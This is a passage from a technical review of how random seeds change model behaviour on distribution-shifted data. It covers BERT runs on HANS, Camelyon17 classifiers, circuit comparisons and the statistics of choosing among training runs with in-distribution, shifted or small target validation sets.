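There is little evidence about differences between pretraining runs for the much larger models now in commercial use, because repeating a run is expensive. Even repeated fine-tuning is uncommon. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds, and uses three itself.

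Seeds can affect one aspect of a model's behaviour and leave another almost unchanged. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied more between three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model than it did with any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, adds another source of chance because the model generates its own training examples at random. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The three runs with the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only one run could have reported an effect in either direction.

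*SD-Search* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning generally produces more variation between seeds than supervised fine-tuning, but its figures are weak evidence for this. Over five seeds, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each of two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.7 points for the supervised method.

Results on size are also tentative. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds per setting. Across seeds, the standard deviation in the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 0.5 points in different settings for a 32-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that larger models vary less, but with only three runs per setting, these estimates are very uncertain.

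Some large "seed" effects come from testing a single model repeatedly without retraining it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models' scores on mathematics problems had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 sampling seeds. Each question on the smaller tests was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

The BERT experiments could measure how much shifted accuracy differs among runs with equal in-distribution accuracy, but none of these results for large models does. Researchers could test this for fine-tuning by starting several runs from one released model, keeping those with equal in-distribution accuracy, and comparing their answers on the same shifted examples. Measuring the contribution of pretraining would require a developer to pretrain a large model several times and release the results.

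## Evidence that equal-scoring runs follow different rules

Two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy can really differ on shifted data without having learned different rules. A two-class classifier usually computes a score for each example and compares it with a *decision threshold*. In the invented example of an unfamiliar stain, the runs ranked the patches equally well, but the stain raised the scores by a different amount in each run, so the same threshold was misplaced by a different amount in each.

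### One rule with a misplaced threshold

Moving the threshold corrects a run whose scores have all risen together, but it does not help a run that relies on a feature that is no longer informative.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) distinguishes these cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the stain example, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 61% to 72%, but every run had an AUC of 0.999. Moving each run's threshold by the right amount would restore the 98.7% accuracy they all had at the training hospitals. A network that relies on a stain colour unrelated to the label has an AUC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50% wherever the threshold is.

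| Observation on shifted data | Same rule, misplaced thresholds | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Runs with more false positives have fewer false negatives | Errors concentrate on examples with a particular feature |
| Accuracy across runs | A smooth continuum | Often separate clusters |
| Loss on the straight line between two runs' weights | No reason for a barrier | Barriers between clusters |
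| Resetting each run's threshold | Removes most of the spread | Leaves most of the spread |

Only the last row tests the threshold explanation directly. Runs can follow different rules and still form a continuum, as in the two-weight model, where the difference between the weights can take any value. Loss barriers are also ambiguous evidence. If two networks differ only in the constant added to the final score, the usual training loss has no barrier between them, because it is a convex function of that constant. But real runs differ in millions of weights, and a barrier could separate two runs that make the same predictions.

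*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for the direct test, using networks that detect an eye disease. The procedure keeps the weights fixed and uses 10% of the images from the new dataset to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared). It then measures accuracy on the other 90% with both the old and the new threshold, and averages over 200 random splits. Applying this to many runs of one recipe would show how much of their spread in accuracy disappears with a new threshold. On Camelyon17, the split should keep each slide's patches together.

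### Barriers between fine-tuned BERT runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for clusters among the 100 BERT runs that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI. They moved in a straight line between the weights of two runs, θ_A and θ_B, as Kwok and colleagues later did. This *linear interpolation* passes through networks with weights

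θ(α) = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B,

where α goes from 0 to 1. They calculated the *barrier height* relative to a straight line between the losses L at the two ends:

barrier height = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − α · L(θ_A) − (1 − α) · L(θ_B)].

This measure can miss a bump in the middle of the path. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls back to 0.3 and ends at 0.5. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, even though it rises by 0.15 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the *convexity gap*, the greatest barrier height on any part of the path, which is 0.15 here. They calculated it for every pair of runs, using the loss on 512 MNLI examples with α in steps of 0.1, and grouped the runs by these gaps.

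| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Standard deviation on MNLI (points) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HANS accuracy where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on HANS (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

HANS was not used to form the clusters, so the 20-point gap is good evidence that where a run's weights lie is related to how it handles shifted data. But based on the figures in the table, cluster membership explains only about 29% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy. Most of the variance is within the larger cluster, where no comparable barriers separate the runs.

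The clusters' in-distribution scores are also not exactly equal. They differ by half a point on MNLI, which is more than twice the standard deviation within either cluster. Juneja and colleagues respond that HANS separates the clusters more cleanly, but the difference in separation is small. The best run in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS and 1.0 below it on MNLI.

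Better evidence of different rules comes from the constituent shortcut, the assumption that any complete grammatical unit inside the premise is true. Runs that avoid it tend to fall in the smaller cluster, which does worse on lexical overlap. If these runs had a lower threshold for predicting entailment, they would do worse on both. Juneja and colleagues interpret runs in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words, and runs in the larger cluster as using sentence structure, including misleading structural shortcuts. The subsequence shortcut doesn't separate the clusters well.

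### How far a threshold could explain HANS

Juneja and colleagues found that, within each HANS category, runs with higher accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails tend to have lower accuracy on examples where it works. A decision threshold that varies between runs would produce this pattern, but so could weaker reliance on the shortcut in some runs.

By a rough calculation, differences in the threshold for predicting entailment could account for the whole range of lexical-overlap accuracies. The calculation assumes that the model's entailment scores for each kind of pair are normally distributed, with the same separation between the two kinds in every run. If a run is 55% accurate where the shortcut fails, the best observed result, and 93% accurate where it works, the separation is 1.6 standard deviations. Lowering that run's threshold until it is 5% accurate where the shortcut fails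 would make it 99.9% accurate where the shortcut works. Both results are within the observed ranges.

A common threshold fits the results for separate constructions less well. If scores for both constructions were equally spread out, a threshold change large enough to raise accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from the average of 19% to the best run's 66% would also raise accuracy on passives from 1% to about 15%, but no run exceeded 4% on passives. For one threshold to fit both results, the passive scores would have to be more than twice as widely spread as the swap scores.

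A threshold may therefore explain much of the variation within the larger cluster, but probably not the opposite results on the lexical-overlap and constituent cases. Calculating the AUC for each construction from the released weights would give a firmer answer.

### What the barriers mean

Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons of different runs, but the best match they found left the neurons in their original order, so differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers. The sharpness of the minima (how steeply the loss rises around a solution) probably doesn't explain them either, since it predicted HANS accuracy much less well than cluster membership did.

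Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between runs in different clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, though ordinary training doesn't seem to follow them. Because these paths exist, the straight-line barriers fit only loosely with McCoy, Min and Linzen's suggestion that runs end in different local minima.

The clusters persisted during training on QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions have the same meaning. Runs near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved towards the larger one later in training, while runs near the centre of either cluster moved further from the boundary. So longer training would not necessarily move the weaker runs into the better cluster.

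On QQP, however, the clusters differ more clearly in distribution than on shifted data. Their average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary questions, a gap of seven times the larger cluster's standard deviation. On questions with rearranged words, the scores were 0.436 and 0.424, a gap of 2.4 times that cluster's standard deviation. QQP is therefore a poor example of runs that tie in distribution. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 runs had substantial barriers to the others. It matched them in distribution and did better on sentences from other sources, but one run can't establish a pattern.

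The clusters also depend on the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and it did better on lexical overlap. Training BERT's new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the clustering but only slightly changed the distribution of lexical-overlap scores. This is consistent with the estimate that the clusters account for less than half of the spread in HANS scores.

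### Different classifiers on the same features

*Predicting is not Understanding* includes an artificial image task in which the rules are easier to identify. Each image has four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. During training, all four tiles indicate the same label. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomises the other three.

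Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to use only the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was 99.8% when the digit tile was informative, and about 50% when only the house number or the vehicle was. A misplaced threshold can't explain the 50% results, because an output based only on a randomised tile contains no information about the label. Eight other networks were trained to use different features and then fine-tuned. Their best accuracies on the four test sets were 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, close to those of networks trained for each test. Different rules therefore fitted the training data, but ordinary training repeatedly produced the easiest one.

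The same method widened the range of accuracies on Camelyon17 when it retrained only the final classifier. The frozen network turns each patch into 1,024 numbers, and a linear classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of them. To make two classifiers differ, the method adds a penalty based on the angle between their weight vectors w₁ and w₂:

cos²(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂)² / (|w₁|² · |w₂|²).

The penalty is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. With 1,024 dimensions, many perpendicular vectors respond to patterns that rarely occur in real images, so another constraint keeps the weights close to directions in which the data vary.

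The next table gives accuracy at the fifth hospital for one frozen network. The last three rows report the best of 12 classifiers, averaged over six repetitions.

| Training of the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% |
| Penalty for similar classifiers | 74.6% |
| Penalty and constraint to real variation | 81.6% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and combination of the best features | 82.5% |

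With ordinary training, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points, so the classifier's seed has almost no effect, and the differences between fully retrained networks must come from earlier layers. But the frozen features contain information that the ordinary classifier uses badly, so part of the failure at the new hospital occurs in the final layer.

Repeating the procedure on all ten networks from Koh and colleagues shows that the features still affect accuracy. The networks scored between 60.2% and 78.5% with ordinary classifiers and between 63.7% and 84.3% with the best classifiers. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.75. Using the best classifiers raised average accuracy by 7 points but reduced the standard deviation between networks only from 7.1 to 6.1 points.

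The best classifiers were chosen using labels from the test hospital, so their scores show how well a classifier can do with these features. A developer without those labels could not count on matching them.

*Predicting is not Understanding* reports no correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at either new hospital. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* examined each frozen network separately, with ten classifier seeds and one to ten epochs of training, and in nearly every network, further epochs slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. Combining the networks and keeping only classifiers trained for ten epochs hid this pattern and left a vertical line of points. Some of the deliberately varied classifiers also had lower in-distribution accuracy, so the full range of their shifted scores includes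 differences between models that were not tied.

### The missing threshold test on Camelyon17

The frozen-feature results could still partly reflect misplaced thresholds. If the average features at a new hospital change by a vector δ, the average score of a linear classifier with weights w changes by w · δ. Classifiers with different weights can therefore have different score changes even if they separate tumour from healthy tissue equally well. The most accurate classifier might use more reliable features, or its w · δ might be small by chance.

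*Predicting is not Understanding* reports accuracy for these classifiers but no AUC. Because half the test patches contain tumour, a researcher could set each run's threshold at its median score without using any labels. In the invented stain example, this would restore 98.7% accuracy in every run. If most of the spread among the real classifiers remained, misplaced thresholds could not be its main cause. The same check on the ten fully trained networks would show whether misplaced thresholds explain the spread between ordinary seeds.

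If resetting the thresholds removed the spread, it would mean that the runs still separated the two classes equally well at that hospital and that a small correction was enough. The runs might still not be using identical features. Different weights could explain why their scores changed by different amounts.

### Small transformers that choose between grammar rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) trained small transformers on the kind of question-forming task that Zhao and colleagues later used. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so the word-order rule and the structural rule both move "does" to the front.

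The shifted test uses sentences on which the two rules differ, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The structural rule correctly moves "does", while the word-order rule moves "doesn't". A model that always follows either rule scores 100% in distribution, but on the shifted test it scores 100% if it follows the structural rule and 0% if it follows the word-order rule.

The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some were *centre-embedded*, meaning a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn sentence above. Others were *right-branching*, with the extra clause at the end. With 50 seeds per dataset, every run reached 100% accuracy in distribution. No run learned the structural rule without centre-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. These statements never showed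 how to form a question from such a sentence, but they made sentence structure useful for predicting the next word.

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement in five proportions and measured how steady each run's shifted accuracy was. They tested it every 2,000 training steps and averaged the absolute changes between consecutive tests. A run that stays at 100% averages zero, while one that alternates between 40% and 60% averages 20 points.

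In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. Runs usually learned the structural rule from mostly centre-embedded data and the word-order rule from mostly right-branching data. With a less uniform mixture, such as 10% right-branching statements, stable runs ended in both groups and more runs kept changing. For a given mixture, the seed therefore determined which rule a run followed and whether it settled.

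The two groups were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. A histogram of final scores for all runs could look continuous even though many runs had settled on one of two opposite rules. The final score of an unstable run depends on when training stops, so some of the apparent variation between seeds is variation over time within each run.

The results also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than five, training on centre-embedded sentences was stable, but the models applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen. A stable run therefore hasn't necessarily learned a general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, runs reliably settled on the structural rule.

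A misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain the stable runs. A general preference for "does" over "doesn't" would help on some sentences and hurt on others, so it would not produce 0% or 100% on a test with both arrangements. Alternatively, all runs might combine the two rules in nearly equal amounts, with the forced choice between two verbs turning small differences into opposite answers. Such runs would have similar losses, so a continuous measure can test this explanation. Zhao and colleagues report that runs in their grammar experiments can still form separate groups when measured by a continuous loss, as they did in the addition task.

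The accuracies of the partly reset Qwen models had split into two groups, and their losses also fitted a single peak poorly (p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak). The two groups differed mainly in answer format, so they do not necessarily reflect different ways of reasoning about the questions.

These experiments show that models trained with different random seeds can learn different general rules, at least when the models have a vocabulary of 72 words. Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to larger models, which learn many tasks at once from much more varied data.

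### Comparing the internal workings of runs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares the *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a task, in 30 small recurrent networks. The networks track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 have 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that met the paper's criterion for carrying the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

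The paper also examines five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differ only in seed. Their task is to identify the recipient in sentences about two people. For each model, the analysis tests all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads. Under a strict criterion, some models need two heads and others need three.

These counts also depend on the cut-off that a set of heads must pass to count as a circuit, so a tiny change can alter the size of the smallest circuit. In one language model, the smallest circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. Different circuit sizes therefore don't establish that two models would behave differently on shifted data.

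Repeating a circuit search on the same network can also give different results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that the results of one common search method vary substantially between repetitions on the same dataset. The more stable method in *Certified Circuits* produced circuits with an average overlap of 97% across repeated searches. A comparison of training runs needs repeated searches on the same network, because variation in the search could otherwise look like a difference between networks.

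Components can also look different but do the same job. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that components in two models must at least share a function to count as corresponding. Its case study compares attention heads that attend to the previous word, across models with different seeds and sizes. Heads in different parts of a model can meet the same functional definition, so a difference in location is weak evidence that two models follow different rules.

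Some recent comparisons find broad agreement between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale internal structure in four runs of a small language model, although it studied only one of them closely and did not identify the source of the remaining differences. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical construction and training set-up, the median gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. For scores well above chance, this is about one percentage point of accuracy. A tenth of the combinations had gaps of at least 0.160, or about eight points, so an average over many constructions could hide the few where results differ substantially between seeds.

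Linking an internal difference to accuracy on shifted data requires many runs. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, points out that researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in one model exists in a model trained from another seed. It cites 2025 work in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and related particular attention patterns to the models' behaviour outside the training distribution. Changing those patterns in a trained model and measuring its accuracy on shifted data would test whether they cause the behaviour.

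## Choosing among runs with in-distribution or shifted validation data

A developer who trains ten runs of one recipe usually deploys only one. Picking a run at random gives, in expectation, the mean accuracy of the ten. Picking by validation score can do better, but only if the score predicts accuracy on the *target* distribution, the data the model will receive in use.

### The expected gain from the best of several runs

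Suppose that target accuracy has a genuine spread of σ across runs, and that its correlation with the validation score is ρ. If a developer trains k runs and keeps the one with the highest validation score, its target accuracy exceeds that of the average run by an expected

gain = ρ · σ · m_k,

where m_k is the expected highest value among k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

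| Number of runs, k | m_k |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The highest of k validation scores is, on average, m_k standard deviations above the mean score. If validation score and target accuracy are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a run whose validation score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected target accuracy ρ·z standard deviations above the mean target accuracy. Choosing the run with the highest validation score therefore gives an expected target accuracy ρ·m_k standard deviations above the mean.

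The benefit of adding runs shrinks quickly. Going from 10 runs to 100 takes ten times the compute but multiplies the gain by only 1.6, whereas doubling the correlation doubles the gain. The gain is an average, and with ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the chosen run is still worse than the average run about one time in five.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that both quantities are roughly normal. It fails when runs either succeed or collapse. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on the target and a failed one 10%. If nine runs in ten succeed, the standard deviation is 24 points, and the rule gives a gain of 37 points from ten runs with perfect validation. But the average is already 82%, so the real gain can't exceed 8 points. If only one run in ten succeeds, the rule again gives 37 points, but the real gain is 44 points, because there is a 65% chance that at least one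 of the ten runs succeeds.

The correlation must also come from runs of the recipe in question. A correlation across many different models is usually far too high, because those models differ much more in quality than runs of one recipe do.

### Validation data from the training distribution

When runs tie in distribution, an in-distribution validation set is almost no help in ranking them. For the ten Camelyon17 runs stopped by in-distribution accuracy, differences at the training hospitals could explain about 5% of the variance at the fifth hospital, a correlation of 0.22. The spread at the fifth hospital was 4.9 points, so picking the run that did best at the training hospitals would gain 0.22 × 4.9 × 1.54, or about 1.7 points, over the average run. The real gain is probably smaller, since some of the variation at the training hospitals is test-set noise, which also made some seeds look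 lucky on CIFAR-10.

In Yang and Park's pretraining experiment, the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included two of the 15 best on the shifted test. A random 27 would include 1.5 on average, so choosing by pretraining loss was hardly better than chance. In-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.51 with shifted accuracy, so selecting on it would capture about half of the gain from a perfect choice.

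The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout each run and computed the within-run rank correlation between accuracies on different test sets. Ordinary language-inference sets had correlations above 0.95 with each other but low correlations with sets built to probe a particular skill. On a test of numerical reasoning, accuracy could differ widely between two neighbouring checkpoints while accuracy on the ordinary data barely changed.

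*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports a trade-off on several datasets, where models with higher shifted accuracy have somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy. In these cases, picking the model with the highest in-distribution score will miss the models that do best on shifted data.

In-distribution validation is still useful for catching runs that have clearly gone wrong. Where accuracy on shifted data tracks in-distribution accuracy, it is also a good guide for choosing between training recipes of different quality. But it can't distinguish between runs with the same in-distribution accuracy.

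### Validation data from another hospital

A developer without any labels from the target hospital may have some from a different unfamiliar hospital. Whether these help depends on how much of a run's advantage carries over from one hospital to another. With standard deviations of 1 point for run effects and 3 points for run-by-hospital interactions, as in the earlier example, true accuracies at two hospitals have a correlation of only 0.1, and choosing the best of ten runs at the validation hospital gains about half a point at the target. Averaging over nine validation hospitals raises the gain to 1.1 points. The gain can't exceed 1.54 points however many validation hospitals are used, because the interaction at the target hospital remains unpredictable. If the two standard deviations were swapped, a single validation hospital would give a gain of 4.4 points.

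The evidence so far from Camelyon17 is discouraging. Koh and colleagues plotted the ten runs of their official baseline by accuracy on data from the fourth hospital, used for validation, and the fifth, used for testing. They concluded that some models do well both in and out of distribution, but that the training and validation data alone are not enough to pick them reliably.

That conclusion is reasonable, though ten runs are too few to show that the fourth hospital is useless. If a sample of ten has a correlation of zero, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.6. With a spread of 6.4 points, even a true correlation of 0.5 would bring an expected gain of nearly 5 points. Stopping each run at its best epoch on the validation hospital also made that hospital less useful for choosing among runs, because it had already brought the scores closer together. A fairer test would stop every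 run after the same number of steps, or use separate patches for stopping and for choosing.

The fourth hospital misleads more clearly in the comparison of training methods. The next table gives average accuracy over ten runs of each.

| Training method | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
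| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |

The order at the fifth hospital is the reverse of the order at the fourth, except for the tie at the top. The differences at the fourth hospital are small enough to be chance, since the gap between CORAL and ordinary training has a standard error of about 1.1 points. But a developer who went by those averages would have chosen CORAL or IRM and lost 6 to 11 points at the fifth hospital.

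Validation data from the fourth hospital may have helped in choosing hyperparameters and stopping points, as opposed to seeds. Using it instead of data from the training hospitals raised average accuracy at the fifth hospital by 4.5 points, but this is weak evidence because the standard error was about 2.5 points. Koh and colleagues made the same comparison on five other datasets. Shifted validation data raised the score by about one point on wildlife photographs and on satellite images, and made no difference on maps of poverty, product reviews or computer code.

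*Predicting is not Understanding* reports the same difficulty with its deliberately varied classifiers. The classifier that was best at the fourth hospital was usually not the best at the fifth, even though neither hospital's data was used in training.

### A small labelled sample from the target hospital

A labelled sample from the target itself removes the problem of hospital-specific advantages, and what remains is noise from the size of the sample. If the noise in a run's validation score has a standard deviation of τ, the correlation between that score and true target accuracy is

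ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

The official Camelyon17 baseline has an average accuracy of about 70%, with a spread of 6.4 points. For 100 labelled images, the binomial formula gives τ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The correlation is then 6.4/√(6.4² + 4.6²) = 0.81, and picking the run that scores best on those images out of ten has an expected gain of 0.81 × 6.4 × 1.54, or about 8 points. If every run's accuracy were known exactly, the expected gain would be 9.8 points.

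| Labelled target images | Correlation | Expected gain from the best of ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 9.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred labels, but the chosen run's target accuracy is still not very predictable. With 100 labeled images, its standard deviation is about 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 for a run picked at random.

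These correlations are probably too low if the developer scores all runs on the same images. A sample with many hard patches lowers every run's score together, which doesn't affect the ranking, because only errors that differ between runs can change it. If the binomial formula overstated the noise variance here by a factor of 2.5, as it did on CIFAR-10, the noise standard deviation would fall from 4.6 to 2.9 points, the correlation would rise to 0.91, and the gain would rise to 9 points.

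Ten patches from each of ten slides are a much better guide to a run's accuracy at a hospital than a hundred patches from one slide, because patches from the same slide are similar.

The gain is much smaller when runs barely differ. With a true spread of 0.25 points, close to that of Jordan's ResNet-18 runs on drawings, 100 images at 70% accuracy give a correlation of 0.05 and a gain of 0.02 points. Reaching the correlation of 0.81 that 100 images give on Camelyon17 would take about 65,000 images. When noise is much larger than the spread, the gain is proportional to the square of the spread, so a developer should estimate the spread before paying for labels.

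*Predicting is not Understanding* set aside a target sample of about 850 patches, 1% of those from the fifth hospital, and compared each classifier's accuracy on this sample with its accuracy on the test data. The correlation between the two accuracies was 99.87%, but the paper repeated only a few of its experiments to measure it.

A correlation as high as 0.9987 depends on which models are compared. For ten ordinary runs with a spread of 6.4 points, 850 independent images would give a correlation of about 0.97. The classifiers in the experiment shared one frozen network, so they probably made many of the same errors, and they were deliberately trained to differ in accuracy. Both factors raise the correlation. The higher correlation hardly matters to a developer, because going from 0.97 to 0.9987 adds only 0.3 points to the expected gain.

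The source of the 850 patches matters more. If they were a random sample, they came from the same ten slides as the test patches, and the result shows that a small sample is enough to rank classifiers on those slides. Ranking them for next year's patients at the same hospital could be harder.

### Setting aside part of a test of shortcuts

Many datasets that probe a particular skill, including HANS, have no official validation split. Zhou and colleagues split each of these datasets into 80% for validation and 20% for the final test. They trained BERT-base with ten seeds and chose the best checkpoint of each run by accuracy on either MNLI or the new validation split. The table shows average accuracy on the final test, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

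| Test set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the matching validation part |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% (1.57) | 64.3% (1.51) |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1% (3.49) | 48.2% (2.64) |
| EQUATE, generated sentences | 41.3% (3.19) | 47.6% (1.86) |
| Word overlap | 59.9% (0.88) | 66.0% (2.70) |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9% (0.33) | 81.0% (0.52) |

Choosing checkpoints this way helped considerably on the sets where accuracy fluctuates during training, but not at all on SNLI-hard, a difficult subset of an ordinary test set. It didn't reliably reduce the spread between seeds, which hardly changed on HANS and tripled on the word-overlap set. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that different seeds produce models that really differ, whichever checkpoint one keeps.

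The unchanged spread on HANS is not surprising, because this procedure selects within each run and keeps all ten. A second step could also choose among the ten runs. With a spread of 1.5 points and a validation set of 24,000 sentence pairs, the rule gives a further gain of up to 2.3 points on sentences from the same templates.

That last condition limits what we can conclude from the improvement. Unless the split keeps each template in only one part, sentences from the same template appear in both, and a checkpoint can do well on the final test because it suits those templates. Zhou and colleagues warn that such sets are easy to overfit and advise against treating the improved scores as benchmark results. Splitting by template would show whether the chosen checkpoint also handles constructions that were not used to choose it.

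### Agreement between runs on unlabelled data

A hospital may have thousands of images and nobody free to label them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use such images to measure *agreement*, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. They compared many pairs of networks and found that where accuracies follow a straight line on the probit scale, agreements do too, with nearly the same slope a and offset b:

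Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution agreement) + b.

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate a and b and then predict each model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. This simple version can't help choose among runs with equal in-distribution accuracy, because it predicts the same shifted accuracy for all of them.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For every pair of models j and k, it sets up the equation

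(x_j + x_k)/2 = Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a · [A − Φ⁻¹(in-distribution agreement)],

where x_j and x_k are the unknown shifted accuracies on the probit scale, and A is the average of the two in-distribution accuracies on that scale. With three or more models, least squares gives an estimate for each.

Suppose that all runs tie in distribution and that every pair agrees equally often there. The term with a is then the same for every pair, so ALine-D ranks the runs by their average agreement with the other runs on the shifted data and chooses the most typical one. This works if most runs have learned a sound rule rather than a shortcut.

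Suppose that, in the imaginary case of stain and shape, seven of ten runs rely on stain colour and three on cell shape. Colour carries no information at the new hospital, so a colour run and a shape run agree on half the patches, while runs of the same kind always agree. On average, a colour run agrees with the other runs on 83% of patches and a shape run on 61%. Choosing the run that agrees most with the others would therefore select a colour run, with 50% accuracy, over a shape run, with 97%. If seven runs relied on shape and three on colour, the same method would select a shape run. The 100 BERT runs resemble the case with mostly colour runs, since the typical run followed the shortcut on sentences with swapped subject and object.

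On Camelyon17, the linear fits are poor. Across models of many designs, Baek and colleagues found an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. ALine-D's predictions of accuracy at the new hospital were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple version and 6.8 to 13.6 for four earlier methods.

ALine-D's average error of 5.5 points in the Camelyon17 test makes it of little use for ranking runs of one recipe. If the runs' accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, guessing the average for every run gives an average error of about 5.1. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because the models in that test differed in architecture. Some of ALine-D's error may also be the same for all models, which wouldn't affect the ranking. One could test this directly by computing each of the ten released networks' average agreement with the other nine at the fifth hospital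 and checking whether that agreement correlates with accuracy.

On Camelyon17, agreement between models on in-distribution data was only weakly correlated with their agreement on shifted data. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer could have learned in advance that in-distribution accuracy would be a poor guide there. A strong correlation across models doesn't mean that in-distribution accuracy is a good guide for choosing among seeds, though. On ImageNet-V2, R² was 0.997 for accuracy and 0.993 for agreement across 50 pretrained models, yet Jordan's runs of a single recipe showed no significant correlation between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

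### How the selection rule changes a comparison of methods

The rule for choosing among trained models can also determine which training method appears best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. For each of nine training methods and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 networks, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They then applied three rules for selecting among these networks.

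*Training-domain validation* keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains, which assumes that the target resembles those domains. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains one network per training domain and tests each network on the domain left out of its training. It then chooses the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the training domains. This treats the domains as draws from a wider population that also contains the target. *Test-domain validation*, also called the oracle, uses labelled examples from the target.

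Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let the oracle evaluate each of the 20 networks only once, at its final checkpoint, with no early stopping. They point out that without some limit, one could train on the target data. They also repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total, so that their error bars include chance variation in the selection.

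| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM's rank among nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 8th |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 6th |
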